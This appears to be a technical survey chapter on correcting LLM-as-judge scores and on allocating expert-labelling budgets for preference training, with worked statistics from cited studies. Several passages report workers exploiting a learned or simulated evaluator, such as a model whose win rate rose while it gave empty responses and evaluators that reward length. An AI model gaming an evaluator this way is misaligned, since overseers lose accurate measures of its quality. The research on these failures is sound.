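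For the evaluator with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, ρ is about 0.62. The methods then compare as follows, with 300 random expert labels, unlimited cheap scores and a true θ of 0.53:

| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 5.6 points | 300 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 7.2 points | 184 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4.9 points | 402 |
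| Prediction-powered, best λ (0.63) | 4.4 points | 484 |

Adding more evaluator scores soon stops helping much. At ρ = 0.7, 3,000 scores make the 300 expert labels as informative as about 541, and no number of scores can raise this above 588. The remaining uncertainty comes from the part of the expert's judgement that the evaluator does not predict, and only more expert labels can reduce it.

The method requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of those under assessment. If the developer chose them through active learning, each label must be weighted to correct for the selection, as in Beygelzimer and colleagues' method. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the evaluator's predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. If the same 300 labels were used to train the evaluator and correct it, the evaluator would look unusually accurate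 on those 300, and the correction would be too small.

A developer could train on 150 labels and correct with the other 150, but each step would then use only half of the labels. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) instead rotate the labels, as in cross-validation, so that each one helps to correct an evaluator trained without it. They report that rotating is consistently more powerful than setting some labels aside, and that its confidence intervals typically vary much less.

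### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that with pass/fail verdicts and randomly sampled labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the optimally weighted estimate. The saving therefore depends entirely on ρ. The paper also shows that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the evaluator agrees with the expert on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the worker it grades succeeds. In that case, however many cheap scores the developer buys, 300 expert labels give an estimate no more precise than 600 expert labels would give alone.

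Suppose a worker produces 90 good outputs and 10 bad ones in every 100, and an evaluator disagrees with the expert on 10 of them. At best, the evaluator catches all 10 bad outputs and wrongly fails 10 good ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 300 expert labels are worth 540. If it misses five bad outputs and wrongly fails five good ones, the 300 labels are worth only 374. If it passes everything, it still agrees with the expert 90% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information, so the 300 labels are worth 300.

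For an evaluator with a 10% error rate, a worker that succeeds on only 10% of a hard task is just as difficult to evaluate as one that fails on only 10%. The difficulty depends on the number of evaluator errors relative to the number of times the rarer outcome occurs. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which an evaluator that makes half as many mistakes as the worker could increase the effective number of labels by up to a factor of four.

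Their experiments suggest that actual gains tend to fall below the limit. They tested language models as evaluators on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GPT-4 on MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot answers. With pass/fail scores, the multiplier exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the evaluator's probabilities instead raised the multiplier, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier studies they review, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled.

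Leaving the scores uncorrected is riskier. An evaluator that agrees with experts on 85% of outputs can misstate a worker's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so it could rank two workers in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart. It can even reverse the whole ranking. Suppose several workers answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question that the evaluator does, plus some others. Every extra correct answer contradicts the evaluator's answer, so the best worker gets the lowest score. Correction would fix the ranking, but in this case the evaluator's scores would add at most 12.5% to the value of the expert labels.

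The limit does not apply where checking an output is much easier than producing it, or where the developer has enough data to train a specialised evaluator. It also allows large savings when a strong model grades a weaker, cheaper one. Grouping the outputs and correcting within each group can help somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely raised the gain above a factor of two when the evaluator was weaker than the model it graded.

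### Five thousand automated labels

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured the gain directly. They studied question-answering systems that first retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. A system follows the desired policy if it answers correctly when it has found the right documents and declines to answer when it has not. With 200 human-labelled cases, the 95% interval for how often one system did this was 0.094 wide. Adding 5,000 labels from GPT-4o mini narrowed it to 0.080, and the average error of the estimate barely changed, from 0.0174 to 0.0170.

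The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 5,000 automated labels narrowed the interval about as much as 75 more human labels would have. The first 500 had already narrowed it about as much as 50 more would have. At $50 per expert verdict and $0.001 per automated call, the 5,000 calls cost $5, while 75 human labels would cost $3,750. But the automated labels only supplement the 200 human ones, and another 50,000 calls would narrow the interval little further.

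The small gain matches the formula for ρ. About 30% of this system's answers were right. When grading them, GPT-4o mini passed 88% of the right answers and 43% of the wrong ones. These figures imply that $\rho^2$ is about 0.17, so an estimate from 200 human labels plus GPT-4o mini's grades should be as precise as one from about 240 human labels alone. The interval for the share of correct answers narrowed from 0.125 to 0.115, which is equivalent to having about 235 human labels.

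### Limiting the error rates

Dorner and colleagues' theorem covers only unbiased methods, so an estimate that accepts some bias can avoid the limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the worker's failure rate and the evaluator's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the observed labels most probable. With few expert labels, this can produce implausible error rates, so the paper restricts each one to a range calculated from the labelled cases.

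Suppose experts have found 20 bad outputs and the evaluator caught 14 of them. The method would then require the evaluator's true detection rate to lie within the 75% credible interval, about 0.57 to 0.79. This range narrows as labels accumulate. The true rate has roughly a one-in-four chance of lying outside the range, in which case the range biases the estimate. The method relies on the reduction in variance outweighing this bias.

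In their tests, the method usually helped modestly. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version with separate error rates for outputs on which the evaluator was more or less confident had an error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The gains were largest when expert labels were scarcest. However, the ranges come from the same labels as the estimate, so they add no information about the evaluator.

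### Comparing two workers

Lee and colleagues give conditions under which developers comparing two workers can measure the evaluator's error rates once and use them for both. The evaluator's chance of passing an output must depend only on whether the output is good, and not on which worker wrote it or how.

When that holds, the sensitivity–specificity correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference. Suppose the labelled cases come from an older worker with 80% good outputs, and the new worker has 50%. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the evaluator passes 78% of the old outputs and 60% of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference adds the two-point gap between the old outputs' true rate and their pass rate, which gives 62%, while the sensitivity–specificity correction gives the correct 50%.

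Correction can make a comparison worse when the evaluator's error rates differ between workers. Suppose two workers each produce 50% good outputs, but the second writes more convincing bad ones, so the evaluator's specificity is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The raw pass rates are 60% and 70%. If the developer corrects both with the first worker's error rates, the results are 50% and 67%. The second worker's false lead grows from 10 points to 17 because the formula divides it by J, which is 0.6. At J = 0.3, a 10-point false lead would grow to 33 points.

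Fiedler (2026) found this on real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In mathematics, J was fairly similar for the two models. In biology, with Mistral Large as the evaluator, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the evaluator's verdicts on Gemma were nearly uninformative. In the harder of the two subjects, a comparison that assumed shared error rates favored the wrong model with high confidence.

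Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each worker and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because an evaluator can have the same J on two workers but different error rates. An evaluator with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ on one worker, and the reverse on another, has J = 0.6 on both. If 50% of the second worker's output is good, correcting with the first worker's error rates would give an estimate of 17%.

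The check also needs expert labels for both workers, which cancels much of the saving that sharing was meant to provide. With those labels, the developer could apply prediction-powered inference to each worker separately. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals stayed close to 95% reliable even when J differed widely between the workers. The method also suits a worker that has changed during training, if the developer collects a new random sample of verdicts on that worker's current outputs.

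### Bias that comparisons cannot reveal

Evaluators that compare outputs instead of grading them raise a more basic problem. Many LLM judges prefer longer or more elaborate answers. An obvious remedy is to add a term for elaboration to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate it along with quality. If output $i$ has quality $u_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, the probability that the evaluator prefers $A$ to $B$ depends on

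$$(u_A + c\,x_A) - (u_B + c\,x_B),$$

where $c$ is the size of the bias.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons cannot determine the style bonus $c$. Suppose an elaborate memo has quality 0.5 and gets a bonus of 1 for its style. Its total is 1.5, the same as if it had quality 1.5 and no bonus. If the developer raises the estimated quality of every elaborate memo by one and lowers $c$ by one, no predicted preference changes. On 48 sets of real evaluator verdicts, every value of $c$ fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The developer can still estimate the evaluator's preference for whichever answer comes first, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

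Software will still report a value for $c$, because a statistical model of this kind usually includes a prior assumption, in this case that quality and elaboration are unrelated. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the resulting correction helped when the correlation between the two was low and did harm once it passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. If the better legal memos really are more detailed, the correction wrongly lowers their scores.

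A few trusted labels can show whether the correction brings the ranking closer to the expert's. In 6,000 test decisions with at least ten labelled items each, this check never wrongly approved a correction, although the sample was too small to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. Alternatively, the developer can write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and have the evaluator compare both with other outputs. The difference between the two versions' results measures $c$. This method needs no expert labels, but it assumes that the expert would consider the two versions equally good.

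The problem was worst for cheap evaluators. GPT-4o mini chose the elaborate answer in every test pair with equal content. Among 15 language models, correction helped five inexpensive ones but not the most capable. On a test built so that elaboration and quality were unrelated, the share of the best five answers that the inexpensive models recovered rose by 0.20 to 0.32.

### Selective evaluation

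A developer deciding whether to send a particular memo needs a reliable verdict on that memo, not a corrected average. In *selective evaluation*, the evaluator gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the other cases go to a more expensive judge.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold so that the verdicts come with a guarantee. The user sets a tolerated rate of disagreement with humans, α, and a probability, δ, that the procedure fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

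$$P(\text{evaluator agrees with human} \mid \text{evaluator gives a verdict}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

They start with a very strict threshold and a few hundred human-labelled comparisons. Among the comparisons that clear the threshold, they count how often the evaluator disagrees with the human, and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the limit is below α, they lower the threshold slightly and test again. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

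For example, suppose α is 15%, δ is 10%, and 200 labelled comparisons clear the threshold. With 20 disagreements, the observed rate is 10% and the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold passes. With 26 disagreements, the observed rate is 13%, but the upper limit is about 17%, so it fails. When Jung and colleagues used the observed rate instead of the upper limit with GPT-4, they reached an 85% agreement target in only 54% of 1,000 trials. Their full method reached it in 91%.

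The threshold is only useful if the evaluator's confidence tracks its agreement with people, and they found that language models overestimate that agreement. They therefore prompt the evaluator several times, each time with a few example judgements from a different annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This method halved GPT-4's calibration error. Human annotators also agreed with each other less often on the cases where the system gave no verdict (82%) than on the rest (90%).

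To save money, Jung and colleagues had a cheap model judge first and passed uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If no model was confident enough, the system abstained. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63% of comparisons, and GPT-4 supplied less than a fifth of those verdicts. On summaries of online posts, with a 90% target, it gave verdicts on 56%.

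The developer could send the abstentions to human experts, although Jung and colleagues did not test this. At 63% coverage, the experts would have to judge 370,000 of one million outputs, at a cost of $18.5 million. Selective evaluation makes individual verdicts more trustworthy, but it would cut the bill in the original budget example by less than two-thirds, whereas relying on the evaluator for every output would cut it by more than 99%.

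The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting the thresholds on some chatbots' outputs and applying them to other chatbots' outputs, and the target still held in more than 90% of trials. A worker that has learned to exploit the evaluator would be a harder test. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted cases, so a 10% disagreement rate could mean a 5% rate on most subjects and a 55% rate on a specialty that makes up a tenth of the cases.

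Abstention can also distort measurement. Dorner and colleagues note that an evaluator that abstains more often when a worker does badly will make that worker look better. Suppose an evaluator judges 63% of a worker's outputs and abstains on the rest. If 80% of the judged outputs are good but only 40% of the others are, the worker's true score is about 65%, not 80%. Expert verdicts on a random sample of 300 abstentions, rather than all of them, would be enough to reveal most of the gap when combined with a correction for the evaluator's errors on the outputs it judged.

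## Simulation experiments on spending a labelling budget

### Why experimenters simulate the judge

Testing whether a careful choice of verdicts leads to a better worker would be extremely expensive with expert judges. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared two ways of choosing cases in 27 combinations of task, worker and judge, with three training runs for each method in each combination, or 162 runs in total. If each run had used 10,000 expert verdicts at $50, the labels would have cost $81 million. Like most researchers in this area, they used simulated judges instead.

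A simulated judge doesn't tire, and its standard stays fixed because its weights do. An experimenter can add random noise to its verdicts, but the distribution of that noise stays the same from the first verdict to the twenty-thousandth. People are less consistent. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the paper's authors independently compared the same 50 pairs of outputs on each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries, where chance would produce about 50%. People's judgements can also depend on effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models annotators who work with an AI assistant and catch more of its errors the harder they try. Its payment scheme keeps them trying by including tasks on which the assistant is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus for correct answers.

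These omissions probably make active learning look better than it is. Many selection rules give the judge mostly difficult cases, on which people disagree more often and presumably tire faster. If an expert grows stricter halfway through, the early and late verdicts will conflict, and a selection rule could wrongly treat the conflict as something the evaluator has yet to learn.

### A tenfold saving

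The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to write responses that a simulated judge would prefer. The judge was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gave each response in a pair a reward, converted the two rewards into a preference probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and chose between the responses at random with that probability. The researchers wanted the judge's preferences to be more complex than a model of Gemma's size could express, because human preferences may be too.

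They used 200,000 prompts for training, with one verdict per prompt, and compared four algorithms:

- **Offline:** The original worker writes every response. Once all the verdicts are in, the developer fits a reward model and trains the worker on its scores.
- **Periodic:** The developer repeats the offline procedure after every 400 batches of 64 verdicts, and the newly trained worker writes the next responses.
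- **Online:** The developer adjusts the reward model and the worker after every batch of 64. The current worker writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them, picked at random.
- **Information-directed exploration:** This works like the online algorithm, but it picks the two responses whose comparison should be most informative.

To find that pair, the last algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 small predictors to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. Predictor $Z$ gives a probability $p_Z$ that the judge will prefer response $A$ to response $B$, and the algorithm sends the pair with the largest variance across predictors:

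$$\text{choose } (A,B) \text{ to maximise } \operatorname{Var}_Z\bigl[p_Z(A \succ B)\bigr].$$

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The available pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a verdict on it would provide almost no information. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

The researchers measured success by the *win rate*, the average probability that the judge prefers the trained worker's response to the original worker's, on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 verdicts, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000. At $50 a verdict, that is less than $1 million instead of $10 million. However, the same simulator supplied both the training verdicts and the final score, so the result shows how quickly a worker can learn to score well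 with that simulator, and exploiting the simulator's quirks would count as success.

The paper also gives a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain at one million verdicts, but this is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each algorithm's win rate after $n$ verdicts with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended the curves until offline training needed a billion verdicts to keep up. That is 5,000 times more than the 200,000 they had. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 verdicts to 1,000 at a million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million verdicts would be about 70. The curve also assumes that every algorithm's win rate eventually approaches 100%.

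### How much comes from choosing

Information-directed exploration differs from offline training mainly in that it updates continually and chooses its comparisons. The online algorithm updates continually but does not choose, so comparing it with information-directed exploration shows what choosing adds. Asghari and colleagues plot all four algorithms and conclude that updating and choosing each bring large gains. But the tenfold figure is for both together, and the paper does not divide it between them, so it does not measure what active learning alone saves.

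One advantage of continual updating is that the verdicts always concern responses like those the worker currently writes. Another is that the reward model lets the worker learn from responses nobody has judged, which is the semi-supervised way of saving judgements that Christiano proposed. After each batch of 64 verdicts, the worker trains on 512 ordered pairs of responses. The 64 judged pairs, each taken in both orders, make up 128 of these, and the reward model supplies the preferences for the rest. The researchers could not get competitive results when they tried to update the worker without a reward model.

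They also had to keep the training stable, because earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In their basic rule, a response's training signal is $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that it beats its rival. If $p$ is 0.7 for the better response, it gets +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. The researchers add a small positive number to every signal. If that number were 0.01, the signals would be +0.21 and −0.19, making the worker slightly more likely, on balance, to repeat responses it has already written. This prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

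The main practical obstacle is delay. Collecting 20,000 verdicts in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, which would take 18 years with an expert panel that needs three weeks per round. The periodic algorithm would need only eight rounds for all 200,000 verdicts, but its first update comes after 25,600 verdicts, by which time the full method has matched offline training.

### Direct preference optimisation

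Oh and colleagues tested selection with a different training method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, set out the derivation. Suppose the developer wants a worker that earns high rewards $r$ but stays close to a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the worker before preference training. If β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away, the best worker gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

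$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the worker's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\bigr].$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the worker's own probabilities are enough to predict the judge's choice:

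$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

DPO adjusts the worker to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. For example, suppose β is 0.5 and training has made response $A$ twice as likely as it was under the reference model and response $B$ half as likely. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, so the predicted chance that the judge prefers $A$ has risen from 50% before training to 67%.

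The worker is, in effect, also its own evaluator. This removes a training stage, but the worker learns only from pairs the judge has compared.

### Random choice

Oh and colleagues used DPO *online*, with the current worker writing the responses throughout training. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and their judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. One method sent random pairs of responses to the judge. The active method first picked the prompts on which the worker's responses were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest implied difference in reward.

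Active selection brought no consistent gain. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons. When GPT-5 judged general instruction-following, the worker trained on random pairs beat its starting point 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the worker trained on actively selected pairs.

Active selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the worker took 181 seconds on a GPU, about 20 times the 9 seconds for random choice. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify, and it is when a model supplies the verdicts almost for free. It would hardly matter with expert judges, because at $10 an hour for the GPU, the extra time costs about 50 cents, or 1% of a $50 verdict. The stronger objection is that the active method did not produce better workers.

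Active selection seemed to prevent some collapses. In one collapsed run, Gemma 2B ended up giving an empty response to every prompt the researchers sampled, while its win rate rose above 70%. On the harmlessness task, Gemma 2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general ability benchmarks when it trained on random pairs with a safety-focused judge, and 12.4 points with the weak judge. With active selection, it gained 0.1 points with the safety-focused judge and lost 0.4 with the weak one.

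Each of these averages covers only three runs. The 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing. The protection failed in other cases. On general instruction-following, Gemma 2B lost more than nine points on average under both methods with one of the judges. With the weak judge, Llama 3.2 3B lost nine points under active selection and gained one under random choice.

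### Choosing pairs with a large gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, responded to each prompt. An ensemble predicted the quality of every response and the uncertainty of that prediction, a selection rule picked two responses, and a large Qwen model judged them. The researchers then used the judged pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter worker with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. The worker's figure averages tests of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat.

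| Pair sent to the judge | Worker trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a 32B and a 0.6B Qwen model, with no verdict | +0.137 | +0.100 |

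Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.008 for the worker and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. For DPO, choosing the most uncertain comparisons was worse than choosing at random, while choosing pairs with a large predicted gap was much better. Workers trained on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones, and the researchers base their claim that selection needs as little as one-sixth of the labels on this result. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full unselected set, so selection saved closer to a third of the labels there.

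The method in the last row uses no verdicts and simply assumes that the larger model's response is better, yet it produced the highest average for DPO. On these benchmarks, much of the benefit seems to come from contrasting a strong response with a weak one, regardless of the judge's verdict. But the same assumption produced by far the worst reward model, so a developer who wants an evaluator that reproduces an expert's judgement still has to buy verdicts.

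*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, is the source of an older, often-quoted estimate that active learning made labels 2.6 times as efficient. The team trained reward models to grade each step of a mathematical solution. A small reward model rated how convincing 1,000 solutions to each problem were. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the most convincing ones with a wrong final answer, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. In this test, the labels came from a large reward model rather than people. The team had also selected convincing wrong answers when collecting 800,000 human labels, but could not afford to repeat the collection without selection to see whether it had helped.

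Their rule also depends on an automatic check of the final answer, which can show without human labelling that the evaluator has overrated a solution. There is no such check for a legal memo. When they retrained the selecting model as new labels arrived, the process became unstable and the results were no better.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measure their tenfold gain against offline training, in which the worker that writes the responses never changes. Oh and colleagues' random baseline already uses fresh responses from the current worker, so it has much of the benefit of continual updating before any selection begins. The comparable result from Asghari and colleagues is the gap between their online and information-directed algorithms, for which there is no published multiple.

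The training algorithm probably matters as well. A comparison between two excellent memos can help a reward model by teaching it that their quality is similar, but DPO uses the same verdict to make one memo more likely and the other less likely. This would explain why the most uncertain comparisons hurt the DPO worker in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments but not the reward model. *Active Reward Modeling* selects comparisons by the information they add to a reward model's final layer. This method likewise favours moderate differences in reward over large ones, and the paper reports better results than with rival selection rules.

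But DPO can't be the whole explanation, because large-gap selection worked well with it. Han and colleagues also report consistent gains with DPO when they choose the most informative comparisons from a large pool of responses. They choose every pair before collecting any verdicts, so their method would suit a slow panel of experts.

Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large gaps, but all its candidates came from a single worker, so the real differences in quality were probably much smaller than among 30 models of very different sizes. The rule also measured the gap by DPO's implied reward. At the start of training, the worker is identical to the reference model, so the implied gap is zero for every pair. Later, a large gap marks a pair on which the worker already has a firm prediction, and a verdict on that pair is unlikely to have much effect.

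Model size explains less. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much before preference training that selection has little left to add, but the workers that benefited in the other two studies were larger, at eight and nine billion parameters, than their largest, at seven billion. The amount of data may be part of the answer, because Oh and colleagues used about 10,000 prompts per task and the advantage that Asghari and colleagues found grew with the number of verdicts.

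Of these studies, the one by Melikidze and colleagues comes closest to separating the factors, because it tried the same selection rules on the same candidates with both DPO and a reward model. But the candidates were generated in advance by a fixed set of models, so the results do not show whether choosing large gaps would help when every candidate comes from the current worker. For now, the case for judging the current worker's outputs is stronger than the case for any particular selection rule. Random choice from those outputs is the baseline a rule should beat.

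### Many weak labels or a few good ones

A developer can also get more labels for the same budget by buying less reliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained Llama 3 8B to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. Good labels were the true answers. Weak labels came from a much smaller model and cost a tenth as much. They trained the model on the weak labels first and then on the good ones. The table shows the best accuracy at each budget, with budgets converted to prices of $50 for a good label and $5 for a weak one.

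| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $850 | 60% | 100% |
| $3,250 | 70% | 100% |
| $12,850 | 77% | 90% |
| $51,250 | 82% | 30% |
| $204,850 | 87% | 0% |

The developer should buy only weak labels when the budget is very small, because it would buy too few good ones to learn from, and only good labels when the budget is large. In between, a mixture is best, because the model can learn roughly what the task is from the weak labels and then be corrected with the good ones. At $12,850, the best mixture spends about half the money on each kind. If these thresholds carried over to expert judgement, the $250,000 budget for 5,000 verdicts would be large enough that weak labels would not be worth buying.

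These thresholds may not carry over to other settings. The model that supplied the weak labels was trained on 8,000 true answers, which the budgets do not include. A developer who already had 8,000 good labels would have little use for weak ones. The thresholds also fall as models improve. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten training examples, so weak labels did not help at any budget.

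Mallen and Belrose also tried active learning, buying good labels for the cases the model was least certain about after its weak training. Accuracy rose only at the $12,850 budget, from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error.

Banerjee and colleagues compared real human preference data with data that language models had written and labelled. They estimated the human data at $1.30 per comparison and the synthetic data at one or two cents. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000. For helpfulness, two of the three workers did better with human data, but only at $13,000. For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data, and a small amount of it could do harm. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and the model needed 10,000 to reach 52%.

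This is weak evidence about the value of a human verdict itself. The two kinds of data differed in their conversations and responses as well as their labels. The final score came from another language model, which may have similar preferences to the models that produced the synthetic data. The human labels were also crowd work at $1.30, not expert judgements at $50.

Mixing synthetic and human data did not help. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data, but 52% to 56% with mixtures. Mallen and Belrose found that combining two kinds of data did help, possibly because their model was trained on the good labels last, whereas Banerjee and colleagues combined both kinds in one run. Developers of commercial-scale reward models do combine them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes tens of millions of automatically curated comparisons and fewer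 than 500,000 that people verified, which cost $0.10 to $0.70 each. It credits the human-verified comparisons, a couple of percent of the total, with most of the improvement.

The best split also depends on what the labels are for. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, derive how to divide a budget between true labels and preferences for estimating a statistic rather than training a worker. For a developer who needs a whole dataset labelled to a guaranteed accuracy, *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) applies the same idea as selective evaluation by having an expert label only the cases on which the cheap model is least certain.

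Confidence can be badly misleading when a worker supplies its own cheap labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems by treating each model's most common answer to a problem as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, because each wrong majority answer earned a reward and became more common. Buying true answers for a limited number of problems did not prevent the collapse when the researchers chose those problems at random or by the distribution of the model's answers.

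Wang and colleagues had success buying the true answers that would change the training signal most. Suppose a model answers a problem four times, and three of the answers agree. If the majority is right, the true answer changes nothing, and their measure of the change is 0. If all four answers are wrong, the measure is 2, because the correction only removes a false reward. If the fourth answer is right, the measure is 4, because the correction also reverses the direction of training. Calculating this measure requires the true answer, so they trained small classifiers to predict the measure instead. Their method keeps the majority answers that look reliable, buys true answers where the predicted change is largest, and discards the remaining problems. With true answers for 20% of the problems, its results were consistently better than those from training on majority answers alone, and much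 closer to those from training with every true answer.

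## Simulation experiments on optimising against a learned evaluator

The evaluator will make some mistakes, however carefully a developer chooses which verdicts to collect. Training a worker on the evaluator's scores tends to make those mistakes more common and more serious. With a simulated judge, researchers can observe this at every stage of training.

### Why test accuracy is not enough

Suppose an evaluator's score is the judge's score plus an independent random error, and that the judge's score and the error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This evaluator would rank 75% of random pairs the way the judge does. But when it gives an output a score of 3, the judge's score is only 1.5 on average. The other 1.5 is error, because choosing the highest-scoring outputs also favours those that the evaluator overrates.

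Random error like this makes the evaluator too optimistic, but it doesn't make training harmful. An output with a score of 6 would be worth 3 on average, so higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as scores rise, which can happen because training changes what the worker writes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of an evaluator that has learned to reward length. The worker keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped improving them, and a test set of ordinary answers can't reveal the mistake.

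Average accuracy can also hide errors among the best outputs. An evaluator might reliably separate bad legal memos from decent ones but rank the excellent ones at random. It would do well on a mixed test set but be useless for improving a worker that already writes decent memos. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends on how closely the evaluator matches the judge on high-quality outputs, rather than across all outputs.

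### Measuring how far a worker has moved

Researchers usually measure the change in a worker by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the original. If the original worker gives response $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the new one gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the worker more often gives responses that the original rarely gave. For a worker with only two possible responses, moving from a 50–50 split to 90–10 gives a KL divergence of 0.37.

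A developer can also optimise against an evaluator without any training. In *best-of-n* selection, the worker writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for the resulting divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a worker always gives the same response, choosing among 100 copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero. The formula is accurate when the worker rarely repeats itself.

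### The rise and fall

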